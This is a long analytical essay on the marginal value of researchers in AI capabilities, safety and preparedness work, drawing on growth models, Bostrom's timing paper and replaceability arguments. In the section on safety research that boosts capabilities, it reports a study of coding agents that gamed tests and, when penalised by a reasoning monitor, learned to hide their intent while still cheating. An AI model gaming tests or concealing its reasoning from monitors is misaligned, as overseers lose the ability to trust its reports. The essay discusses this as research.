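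Hallquist (2013), in *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, attributes part of this view to a tendency to give lone geniuses too much credit. People sometimes name Einstein as the inventor of the atomic bomb, although he supplied only some early theory and the Manhattan Project needed over 100,000 people. Thomas Edison depended on the staff of his Menlo Park laboratory, which some regard as his most important invention. Scientists increasingly share Nobel Prizes, and single-author papers have become rare. Hallquist also suggests that the bias evolved among hunter-gatherers, whose main achievements were often the work of one person, but this is speculative and his other evidence doesn't depend on it.

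Modern research takes many people, as shared bylines show, but those people may not be equally hard to replace. A group of fifty might include one person without whom it would have studied something else.

Yudkowsky claimed more generally that "human science scales ludicrously poorly with increased numbers of scientists". He pointed out that 1970–2010 had vastly more scientists than 1930–1970 but, as far as he could tell, no more progress. He argued that some work must happen in sequence and that some ideas have to wait for an older generation to die. Hallquist agreed that an extra decade helps science more than extra people do, but he thought science scales less badly than Yudkowsky claimed. He believed that problems get harder, so keeping up the same pace takes more people, as at Intel.

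If Yudkowsky is right, a few exceptional people may achieve a lot in a large field, but an ordinary newcomer achieves almost nothing. His argument therefore supports giving talented researchers freedom and time more than it supports recruiting widely.

The small-team view has fared badly in capabilities research. One of Hallquist's readers suspected that the easiest path to AI was to throw "a ton of bodies and computing power at the problem", without deep philosophical insight. The systems of 2026 came from companies with thousands of employees and billions of dollars' worth of chips. The question is more open for safety research, because part of the field still lacks an agreed plan that more staff could carry out.

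### Whether an early gain compounds

Unlike most sciences, capabilities research makes a product that can help with the next round of research. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, considered the central question to be the returns on cognitive reinvestment. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, where physicists tracked *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. In December 1942 *k* reached 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until Enrico Fermi shut the reactor down. Fermi could calculate in advance when the reaction would become self-sustaining, but Yudkowsky thought that nobody understood AI well enough to make a similar calculation.

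An extra neutron still has some effect when *k* is below 1. If *k* is 0.6, it leads on average to 0.6 neutrons in the next generation and 0.36 in the one after. The average total across all generations, including the first neutron, is 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5.

We can express the same idea for AI research with a simple growth equation. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI algorithms, so that *A* doubles when it takes half as much computing to train a model to a given level. Then

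d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^*ε*

where *c* stands for human effort and computing power, both held fixed for now. The exponent *ε* is the percentage by which progress speeds up when *A* rises by 1 percent. It is higher if better AI helps a lot with research, and lower if good ideas quickly become harder to find. Dividing by *A* gives a growth rate of *c* × *A*^(*ε* − 1), which falls over time if *ε* is below 1, stays constant if it equals 1 and rises if it is above 1.

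Suppose *A* is tripling every year when a researcher finds a one-off improvement of 1 percent.

| *ε* | Lead after 1 year | Lead after 1.75 years | How much sooner any later level arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 0.5% | 3.3 days |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 3.3 days |
| 1.5 | 2.2% | 32% | 3.3 days |

The lead is the percentage by which *A* exceeds what it would otherwise have been on the same date. With *ε* at 1.5, the lead grows very large because the equation sends *A* to infinity after 1.8 years, though no real system would follow it that far. Yet the explosion arrives only 3.3 days sooner, because the pace depends only on *A* and a field that gains 1 percent today just moves that far ahead on the same curve.

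An early gain therefore compounds if one compares the two histories' levels on the same date, but only shifts the curve if one compares the dates on which they reach the same level. A company racing a rival cares about the level, because a lead of 32 percent might be decisive. For the world as a whole, the researcher has brought the date forward by half a week, and whether that matters depends on the value of an earlier date.

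Even this shift shrinks if outside inputs are growing. Once the field has twice as much human effort and computing, it makes the same progress in half the time, so a 3.3-day advantage falls to about 1.7 days. The advantage shrinks further if someone else would have found the improvement. If a rival would have found it six months later, less than a day of the advantage remains when *ε* is 1.5, and none remains when *ε* is 1.

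*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate how close AI research is to the threshold at which progress would sustain its own acceleration. The paper measures AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimates that AI would reach the threshold if each extra point made AI research 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported, in a survey the company published with Claude Mythos Preview, that using Claude made them four times as productive. The paper calculates a gain of about 9 percent a point by spreading this fourfold increase over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and the later Claude Opus 4.8.

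On these figures, the feedback has roughly 0.6 of the strength it needs to sustain itself. A permanent 1 percent increase in research effort would then eventually make algorithms about 2.5 percent more efficient, compared with 1 percent without feedback. This gives a capabilities researcher a useful but limited multiplier. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough. They think the engineers probably overestimated their own gains, which would make the feedback weaker, and that the gain per point is rising, which would make it stronger.

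Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reaches a less definite result by separating the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it gets out of each unit of computing. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, an explosion followed in 49 percent of cases, though he warns that this isn't a probability. Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from the rate at which AI becomes more efficient at a fixed task. Someone who measured that rate well could change what governments expect without making AI more capable, which is a reason for a small group to do preparedness work.

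Safety research would have the same feedback only if one safety technique made the next easier to find, for instance by letting people trust AI assistants with more of the research. None of these economists estimates how strong that effect is.

### Researchers and computing power

New ideas about AI usually need testing, and tests use computing power that other researchers also want. How much an extra researcher adds therefore depends on whether she can make up for a shortage of computing power. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. When the cost of a researcher rises by 1 percent relative to the cost of computing, companies use *σ* percent more computing per researcher. If *σ* is above 1, either input can largely replace the other, but if it is zero, they work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries.

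Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated *σ* from wages, staff numbers and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and the companies used far more of it per person. Taken at face value, the data give an elasticity of 2.58, which would make researchers and computing good substitutes.

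But the models also grew, so researchers may learn little about the largest models of 2024 from an experiment that would have been informative about a small model in 2016. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis, measuring computing by how many experiments it would allow at close to the size of the company's largest models. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity near zero would make researchers and large experiments almost perfect complements.

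One more researcher today would add about the same amount under either result. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its money sensibly, 1 percent more of any input increases its research effort by 1 percent times that input's share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. In a company with 1,000 researchers, one more average researcher would then add a third of 0.1 percent to the research effort. Even if progress sped up by the same percentage, the company would gain only about three hours a year. A researcher fifty times as productive would add about six days.

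The elasticity matters once AI systems supply a lot of extra labour. Suppose a company spends equally on labour and computing, and AI then increases its labour tenfold while its computing stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort after the increase | Gain from a further 1% of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times as much | 0.8% |
| 1 | 3.2 times as much | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.08 times as much | almost none |

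If the elasticity is near zero, another ordinary capabilities researcher will soon add almost nothing, because experiments will be the only scarce input. Researchers who get more out of each experiment are the exception. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, discovering how to predict a large model's behaviour from experiments half the usual size is equivalent to doubling the computing available for experiments, so a small group that achieved this could have a very large effect. If the elasticity is 2.58, labour stays useful, but AI supplies most of it, so each person contributes a smaller share.

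There is little reason to trust either number. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing at each company and assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* implies a much higher ratio. This error wouldn't change the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, it could distort them badly, especially the lower one. In one of Whitfill and Wu's own checks, a different way of calculating computing prices also reduced the higher estimate to 0.89, below the dividing line.

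People who know the field lean towards an intermediate view. Tom Davidson argues in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that labour can replace computing power more easily in AI research than economists' estimates for other industries suggest. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected experiments to be a bottleneck, but thought abundant AI labour could still make progress 2 to 20 times faster by choosing and designing experiments better. The best human researchers contribute in the same way, so on this view AI would eventually compete with them too.

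No study from 2026 has settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and suggest that companies give randomly chosen teams more staff or more computing and compare the results. Tadepalli doesn't re-estimate the elasticity between researchers and the computing used for experiments. In his model, computing is used only to run AI researchers, and he takes the elasticity between research tasks, 0.61, from earlier work.

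His model shows how a human researcher's value could rise and then fall. Suppose AI supplies ten times as much labour as people do. If AI can do only half of the research tasks, people are the bottleneck on the rest, and his equations imply that one more person adds what 3.5 people would have added without AI. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, the figure drops to about 1.2. A capabilities researcher might therefore be most useful shortly before AI takes over most of her work. The same could be true in safety research, if it has similar tasks and can pay for the computing.

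Tadepalli also objects to counting researchers as units of labour. Standard growth models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and most people who have supervised students would presumably agree. If some people could never do certain tasks, however long they tried, one researcher who can do them is worth more than any number who can't. It is unclear how many other researchers can do them too.

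### Setting a direction

A small group can also change what other people work on. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a well-documented case. In 2017 six researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, led by Paul Christiano, described a way to train an AI system on goals that are hard to write down. People compared pairs of short video clips, a second model learned to predict which clip they would prefer, and the system learned to do whatever the second model scored highly. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

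Christiano and several of his co-authors regarded this as safety research. In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to language models and found that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of one with 175 billion that hadn't received this training. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same approach, and other companies adopted it for their own assistants. Six people had helped set a direction that thousands of others followed in both capabilities and safety research.

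An even smaller group may have had some part in it. Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the time, wrote in a comment on Hallquist's post that Christiano first became interested in the area through a puzzle about using cryptography to confine an AI. Christiano then spent more than 200 hours talking to Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI strategy. Muehlhauser used the example to argue that technical problems attract very able young people, so he had a reason to tell the story this way. Nobody knows what Christiano would otherwise have done.

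There are good reasons to doubt that the 2017 work was decisive. The six researchers cited methods for learning from human preferences or rankings that several groups had published since about 2011. Their main advance was to make the approach work with large neural networks and relatively little human effort. Once companies had language models that could write fluently but often failed to answer the question, they had an obvious commercial reason to train the models on people's judgements. In 2021, Google researchers improved their models by training them on written instructions, without reinforcement learning. Without the 2017 work, a similar method would probably have become standard within a few years.

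A demonstration can lead others to start similar work sooner. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes a possible "four minute mile" effect, in which companies work hard to reproduce a breakthrough once they know it is possible. This makes the person who goes first more influential, because many others change their plans at once, but it also means her lead won't last long.

The details of a method may matter more than when it appears. Training on human preferences teaches a model to produce answers that people approve of, and these aren't always true. If another method had become standard first, safety researchers might have spent the following years on a different set of faults. That would be a large effect even if AI assistants had arrived in the same month, though it is very hard to measure. This case alone also can't be used to estimate a newcomer's chances, because it is famous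 for having succeeded. The institute that Muehlhauser ran also tried to set a direction, but most of the field didn't follow.

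## Bringing smarter-than-human AI sooner or making it go better

One more person makes a larger difference in a small field than in a crowded one, whether the work helps or does harm, so we can't tell from a field's neglectedness whether joining it would do good.

A researcher can affect when smarter-than-human AI arrives and how likely it is to end in catastrophe. Capabilities research mainly brings the date forward, and safety research mainly lowers the risk. Preparedness work can affect both, as when a treaty delays a dangerous system and makes it safer in the meantime. Since most jobs affect both, we need to know how large a cut in risk makes up for a year's delay. The answer can differ by a factor of about seven million, depending on whose interests we count.

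### Counting everyone who could ever live

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many lives humanity loses by settling the universe later. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10¹⁰ people, 10²³ people could be alive at once. If each person lived a century, every second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives. If computers around each star ran simulated minds instead, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

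This looks like an overwhelming argument for speed, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people could realistically delay things by years or decades. Suppose that a settled universe would flourish for a billion years and that every year of it is equally valuable. A delay of 10 million years then loses 1 percent of the total, and cutting existential risk by one percentage point gains 1 percent of it in expectation. A year's delay is therefore worth accepting for a cut of one ten-millionth of a point. (Many writers use the phrase for the loss from extinction, as the EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* points out, although Bostrom meant the cost of delay.)

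The argument assumes that future lives would be worth living and that they count about as much as present ones. It also assumes that waiting does no other harm. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the one-off risk of launching AI against the risks humanity runs every year without it. If those other existential risks come to 0.1 percent a year and a successful AI would end them, a year's delay has to cut the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile, which is a million times more than one ten-millionth of a point. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

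### Counting only people now alive

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.73 percent. If AI would end those deaths, a year's delay costs 0.73 percent of living people their future, while extinction costs all of them theirs. The delay therefore breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.73 points. This calculation rests on several assumptions:

- AI that goes well prevents every death, whatever the cause. If it prevented only half, the break-even cut would be 0.37 points.
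- AI that goes badly kills everyone and does nothing worse to them.
- Everyone alive has the same amount to lose, whether they are 8 or 80. This is roughly true if success gives both of them centuries of life. If it gave each person only 20 extra years, someone who died during the delay would lose those 20, while extinction would cost the average person about 60. The break-even cut would then be 0.24 points.
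- People who aren't yet born don't count.
- The death rate stays the same during the delay, with no help from other medical advances.
- The delay has no other effects, such as making a war more or less likely.
- The AI will probably go well. If the risk is still 50 percent after the delay, half of the people who died while waiting would have died anyway, so a cut of 0.37 points is enough.

Even if the cure comes ten years after the AI, delaying the AI by a year also delays the cure by a year, so the delay still leads to about one year's deaths.

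In an earlier hypothetical example, one extra safety researcher lowers extinction risk by one in a million. The last column shows how long her work could delay AI before the harm from the delay cancelled that benefit.

| Who counts | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay | Delay that cancels a cut of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who could ever live, if waiting is otherwise safe | 0.0000001 points | 1,000 years |
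| Everyone who could ever live, with other existential risks of 0.1% a year | 0.1 points | 9 hours |
| Only people now alive | 0.73 points | 72 minutes |

### Bostrom's paper on timing

Bostrom's 2003 article already conceded that anyone who counts only existing people must balance safety against speed. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out that balance. He supposes that the average person has 40 years left, and that superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives people more expected years of life whenever

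(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

so it is better at any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to a life, the limit would be 33 percent.

People can also launch later, once safety research has lowered the risk. Write *m*₀ for the yearly death rate before AI, *m*₁ for the rate afterwards, *p*₀ for the risk of launching today and *r* for the rate at which safety work reduces it. Bostrom finds that the best time to wait is

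*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

In the model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best wait before launch is eight months if the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls at the same rate, the best wait is 9.4 years. Discounting the future at 3 percent a year raises the eight-month wait to 2.6 years. If life after AI is also twice as good, the best choice in the model is to launch at once.

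These results depend heavily on the death rate. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5 percent because people have 40 years left on average, but only 0.73 percent of them will die this year, since most of the world is fairly young. His figure overstates the deaths during a short delay more than threefold. Using 0.73 percent in the same formula lengthens the wait from eight months to nearly 12 years. That is somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. At 1 percent a year, the wait is about nine years.

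We can turn this into a test for a researcher who brings AI forward or holds it back slightly. Let *d* be the yearly death rate, and let a year's wait reduce the risk from *p*₁ to *p*₂. Waiting saves more of the people now alive if

(1 − *d*)(1 − *p*₂) > 1 − *p*₁

| Share of the remaining risk that a year of safety work removes | Waiting is better above this risk, at 0.73% mortality | The same, at 2.5% mortality |
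|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42% | 72% |
| 10% | 7% | 20% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 5% |

The thresholds are almost the same for a day as for a year, because the deaths and the safety work at stake both shrink in proportion to the time. So if accelerating AI by a year would be bad, a capabilities researcher can't argue that three days are too few to do harm.

Many experts put the risk above 7 percent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has said 20 percent, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said 10 to 25 percent for a catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization". On these figures, delay is better even for someone who cares only about people alive today if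 safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, but speed is better if it removes a hundredth. Nobody has measured this rate, though it matters more to the decision than the estimates of doom that people usually argue about.

### Objections to the paper

Most critics objected to the ethics. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit observed that people want things besides more good years of life, such as for the world not to end. He said that in Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery, a planner decides on the operation without considering the patient's preferences. Bostrom replied that he doesn't hold this ethical view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth examining separately.

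In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of using this limitation to avoid responsibility for an argument that policymakers may take literally. He thinks most ordinary people wouldn't accept even a 1 percent risk of being killed in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He also argues that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and Bostrom's paper never mentions consent.

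Some readers took the paper as a recommendation. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarised it under a heading that ended "so we should go for it". But Bostrom writes that the analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy.

Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of people who die. Under the 97 percent figure, a plan certain to kill 96 percent of humanity would then be acceptable if the rest lived for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would reject that plan, even without caring about future generations. Several commenters added that misaligned AI, or AI that obeys a cruel ruler, could do worse than kill people. The model leaves out this possibility, and any serious chance of it lowers the acceptable risk.

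Preparedness work can change these results without changing AI. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-aging medicine would make a longer wait for smarter-than-human AI worthwhile, because fewer people would die in the meantime. People who want both safety and long lives therefore have a reason to support medical research, though he says its progress has been slow.

### The case for speed

The best current defence of building faster starts from the point that waiting is also deadly. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within decades. The world without superintelligence also faces wars and engineered diseases that a well-behaved superintelligence could help prevent. On this view, people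 who ask for delay are also choosing a set of risks and should have to justify that choice.

The argument is also about fairness. The old and the sick can't wait for a safer launch as healthy people can, and people whose lives are bad now have less to lose and more to gain than those who are comfortable. If policy gives extra weight to people who are worse off, as many ethical theories recommend, the best launch date is even earlier.

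Bostrom adds an argument that applies directly to capabilities research. Safety researchers now have to guess what the dangerous systems will look like. Once such a system exists, they can study it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He expects very fast safety progress for weeks or months, then fairly fast progress for about a year, followed by a slowdown. It can therefore make sense to hurry towards the capability and pause just before full deployment, a policy he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, the capability arrives in five years by default, but the best launch date is only 1.3 years away.

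This is a better argument for haste than the death toll alone, because haste is supposed to make the outcome safer. But it works only if the pause happens. A capabilities researcher contributes to the haste, which companies already pay for, and has no control over whether anyone pauses. Bostrom himself says the leading developer is at most a few months ahead. If nobody pauses, her work has merely given safety researchers less time.

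*The standard case for delaying AI* offers another defence of speed, rejecting the comparison between AI and an asteroid. It argues that an asteroid would leave no civilisation, whereas AI systems that replaced people might build one of great moral value. Someone who wants as much well-being as possible, whoever has it, therefore shouldn't automatically prefer a human future. That leaves the harm to people now alive. The essay holds that they do better with faster AI if the risk of extinction is below about 15 percent, but accepts that delay is rational for anyone who thinks the risk is above 50 percent.

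The essay is right that Bostrom's 2003 argument needs a premise about the value of what replaces us. But the essay's conclusion holds only if human and AI futures have almost exactly the same expected value. If the AI future were worth even 1 percent less, cutting the risk of a takeover by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of 100,000 years, as long as waiting was otherwise safe. The essay says we have no evidence either way and should suspend judgement. One commenter answered that the essay can't shift the burden of proof by calling the preference for humans speciesist, since nobody knows whether AI systems would have any moral value. I find the commenter more persuasive, because knowing so little about a replacement we can't undo seems a reason to find out more first.

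Even if speed is good, one more capabilities researcher may not be needed. The field is crowded, and someone who shares these values might save more lives through neglected medical research.

### Protective technology first

Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in 2002 for a policy of advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. The policy tries to avoid a choice between speed and delay. The order in which technologies arrive may be easier to change than whether they arrive. Under this policy, methods of controlling AI should be ready before the systems that need them.

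We can work out when a result that helps both safety and capabilities research is still worth publishing. Suppose 1,400 people do safety research and 14,000 do capabilities research, and a new technique is worth ten years of one person's work to each field. It brings dangerous AI forward by 10/14,000 of a year, or about six hours. The safety field would have done one researcher-year of work in that time, so its net gain is nine researcher-years.

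With these numbers, the technique does harm only if it is worth over ten times as much to capabilities researchers as to safety researchers, because the capabilities field is ten times as large. A technique that makes money is the most likely to exceed that ratio, since thousands of engineers may use it while only a few dozen people apply it to safety. The calculation also assumes that the contribution brings smarter-than-human AI sooner. If computing power is the bottleneck, this side effect is smaller.

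Preparedness work can protect people by speeding up institutions as well as technologies. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that AI will accelerate mathematics and computer science more than fields that need slow experiments, such as drug development, and won't accelerate people much. If a century of technology arrived in a decade, the effect on decision-making would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day during a normal century. They give the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the rules required 15 days' public notice. A lawyer who got such a rule changed in advance would speed up protection without speeding up AI.

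But protective and dangerous technologies are often hard to tell apart. A method for finding flaws in software helps whoever finds them first. The same goes for a better understanding of how AI systems learn, which many safety researchers are trying to achieve.

### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Christiano's work on human feedback, which companies went on to use in their chatbots, is the usual example. In early 2023 he revisited the charge that it had done more harm than good, and he still stood by his reasons for doing it. He thought that without it, people would have underestimated their models for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt when they found out what the models could do. He also warned against treating all progress on human feedback as progress on safety.

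He was judging his own work, so we should expect some bias. His argument about abrupt progress is still reasonable, since gradual change gives governments more time to react, but it is hard to test. If a similar method would have become standard within a few years anyway, both the benefit and the harm come mostly from having it those few years earlier.

OpenAI researchers found the same mixture in 2025, when they studied coding agents that cheat by making tests pass without solving the problem. A second model read each agent's written reasoning and flagged plans to cheat. Penalising agents for these plans at first made them more capable and better behaved, since an agent that can't cheat has to learn the task. With more training, however, the agents learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating. A company that stopped at the first result would have had a better product but might have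 overestimated its safety. The researchers did some good just by reporting the second result, because it gives others a reason not to rely on the penalty.

Safety research can also speed up the release of AI by making people less cautious. Suppose a company will release a system as soon as the risk falls to 10 percent, which it expects to take three years. A new safety technique gets the risk down to 10 percent within one year, so the company releases the system two years earlier, at the same risk as before. This benefits people now alive, because nearly 1.5 percent of them would have died in those two years. For someone who counts all future generations, the technique has achieved almost nothing unless waiting those two years would have been dangerous. Binder similarly warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because selfish actors who value their own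 survival will still take larger gambles than humanity should.

Safety researchers can't entirely avoid speeding up AI, because a safe system must also be useful to replace a dangerous one. But they can choose work that companies have little commercial reason to do, such as detecting models that hide their intentions. That work is less likely to speed up AI and is also more neglected, so both considerations favour it in this case.

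### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky has at different times supported hastening superintelligence, making it safe and stopping it. He writes in *Raised in Technophilia* that he grew up on books that defended technology against people who wanted to regulate it out of existence. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he recalls arguing in 1997 that a superintelligence would be moral. If that were true, there would be little risk to reduce, and the best thing a person could do would be to make superintelligence arrive sooner.

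Yudkowsky later came to think that intelligence doesn't bring good values with it. In his illustration, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. Similarly, an AI that can rewrite itself will tend to keep the goals it starts with, so the goals of the first such mind may determine the future. He now regards everything he wrote up to 2002 as "completely obsolete". By 2008 his aim was safety research, and he was writing about his early plans under the title *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*.

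In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure behind it and on research into better algorithms. According to Bostrom, they would have people build superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and suggest first creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide the process. They disagree with Bostrom mainly about how high the risk is and how fast safety research can lower it. If the risk is 99 percent and safety work makes no progress, the best choice is never to launch, even in Bostrom's basic model.

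Throughout these changes, Yudkowsky thought the stakes were enormous and had good reason to think few people were working on the problem. Those beliefs supported capabilities research, then safety research, then a campaign against the companies and researchers who push AI forward. By his later standards, anyone he persuaded in the 1990s to bring smarter-than-human AI sooner was doing harm, and did more of it because the field was so small.

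His history is a reason to prefer work that would still seem worthwhile if you changed your mind, and testing whether systems are dangerous is a good candidate. In Bostrom's model, imperfect tests can distinguish a terrible system from a passable one, but not reliably a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. They still improve the expected outcome, because people launch sooner when a system keeps passing and wait longer when it keeps failing. People who want speed and people who want safety could both support this work, though it helps only if those in charge are willing to wait when a system fails a test.

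## Whether someone else would do the work

The estimate that one more safety researcher might lower extinction risk by one in a million assumes that the field gains a researcher when someone takes a job. But if that person turns the job down, the employer will probably hire somebody else. Some people conclude that they needn't bother applying for a good job in safety research or preparedness, because someone capable will do the work anyway.

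### The simple subtraction

The standard form of the argument comes from *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013). In its example, Sophie could save ten lives a week by working for a charity in a poor country. Many people apply for charity jobs, so if she declines, the charity will hire someone slightly less efficient, who might save nine. By taking the job, Sophie would therefore save one additional life a week, rather than ten.

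80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* gives the organisation's early example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Another surgeon would have taken the job if she hadn't, so her true impact is less than 100 lives. *Replaceability* (2012) describes a hypothetical surgeon who would perform about 4,000 such operations between the ages of 25 and 70 but tires of the job and retires at 47. Her colleagues work somewhat more until the hospital replaces her, and other surgeons save the 2,000 patients she would have saved.

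An early 80,000 Hours post, *Just what is making a difference*, made the stronger claim that most people would make "almost zero" difference by taking a conventional ethical career, because so many others compete for the same jobs.

MacAskill didn't go that far. He used replaceability to argue that Sophie should take a lucrative job and donate, since nobody would donate in her place. He guessed that a typical graduate could do 40 times as much good this way as by working for a charity. Her donations would pay for two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and half the benefit of her own charity job would happen without her. This gives 2 × 10 ÷ 0.5 = 40, so replaceability accounts for only a factor of two. He also conceded in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complex than the example of ten lives and nine.

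### What happens to the runner-up

Suppose a safety institute offers a newcomer a post in which she would produce 10 units of useful research and the runner-up would produce 8. Subtracting 8 from 10 to estimate her impact leaves out the other work that she and the runner-up could do.

| | Newcomer accepts | Newcomer declines |
|---|---|---|
| The post | Newcomer produces 10 | Runner-up produces 8 |
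| Other work | Runner-up produces 5 | Newcomer produces 3 |
| Total | 15 | 11 |

The newcomer adds 4 units by accepting, not the 2 that simple subtraction gives. But the correction doesn't always favour accepting. If the runner-up would find nothing else useful to do, the total would be 10 if the newcomer accepted and 11 if they declined, so declining would do more good.

The runner-up may displace another candidate by taking a different job, and that candidate then goes somewhere else. *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd 2012) calls this chain of replacements the "Iteration Effect". *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* gives the example of a software developer who takes a job at one charity. The next-best candidate goes to a second charity, and the developer it would have hired goes to a third, where she replaces someone who wasn't fully qualified. All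 three charities end up with better developers, though the first gains very little.

If the posts are equally important, we can add up the effects of a whole chain of replacements. Suppose a field has five posts and six researchers, who would produce 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 units. If the best researcher joins, the field produces 40 units. If she stays away, the other five fill the posts and produce 35. She therefore adds 5 units, although she is only 1 unit better than the runner-up. In this example, her impact is her own output minus that of the least able person who would get a post without her. Baseball statisticians rate players in much the same way, by comparing them with a substitute the team could easily call up.

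A set of simulations posted on the EA Forum tests how much the choice of comparison matters. Each person has a talent level, and each post has a multiplier for how much work its holder can get done. Both follow heavy-tailed distributions, and the most talented people get the best posts. The program then randomly picks a person who could get a post in either of two fields and records which field she would choose under each comparison.

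| Field A | Field B | Count only her own output | Subtract the runner-up's output | Subtract the output of the weakest person hired | Compare total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 talented people, 100 posts | 1,000 average people, 100 posts | 70% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 1,000 people, 100 posts | 100 people, 10 posts | 51% | 26% | 53% | 49% |
| 1,000 people, 100 posts | 200 people, 100 posts | 68% | 56% | 56% | 57% |

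The percentages show how often each method leads to choosing field A. The second row, which compares a large field with a small one, matters most here. Under the full calculation, each field is the better choice about half the time, but someone who compares herself only with the runner-up chooses the small field 74 percent of the time. People in a small field tend to be further apart in ability, so the runner-up looks like a poor substitute. That gap makes little difference once everyone else has moved along the chain. People who like neglected fields partly because "nobody else could do this job" may therefore overestimate the advantage of being hard to replace. The simulations leave out diminishing returns, so they aren't evidence against neglectedness itself.

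The simulations are also quite weak evidence for the method of subtracting the weakest person's output. The table shows how often a method picks field A, not how often it picks the right field, so a coin toss would score 50 percent in the second row and appear almost perfect. The simulations also assume that people who don't get a post achieve nothing and that the number of posts is fixed. Their author gave only a 15 percent chance that people would have noticeably more impact if they adopted this method.

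### How many posts one more applicant creates

If more people want to do a job, employers can pay slightly less and hire slightly more of them. *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (O'Keeffe-O'Dononvan, 2014), a post for 80,000 Hours, uses this to work out how many jobs are created when one more person enters a field. Let *D*, the elasticity of demand, be the percentage by which employers expand their staff when pay falls by 1 percent, and let *S*, the elasticity of supply, be the percentage of workers who leave the field after the same fall in pay.

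Suppose one person joins a field of *N* workers and pay falls by *x* percent. Employers create *DxN*/100 posts, and *SxN*/100 existing workers leave. The number of new posts has to equal the newcomer minus the people who left, so

*DxN*/100 = 1 − *SxN*/100

and therefore

rise in employment = *D* / (*D* + *S*)

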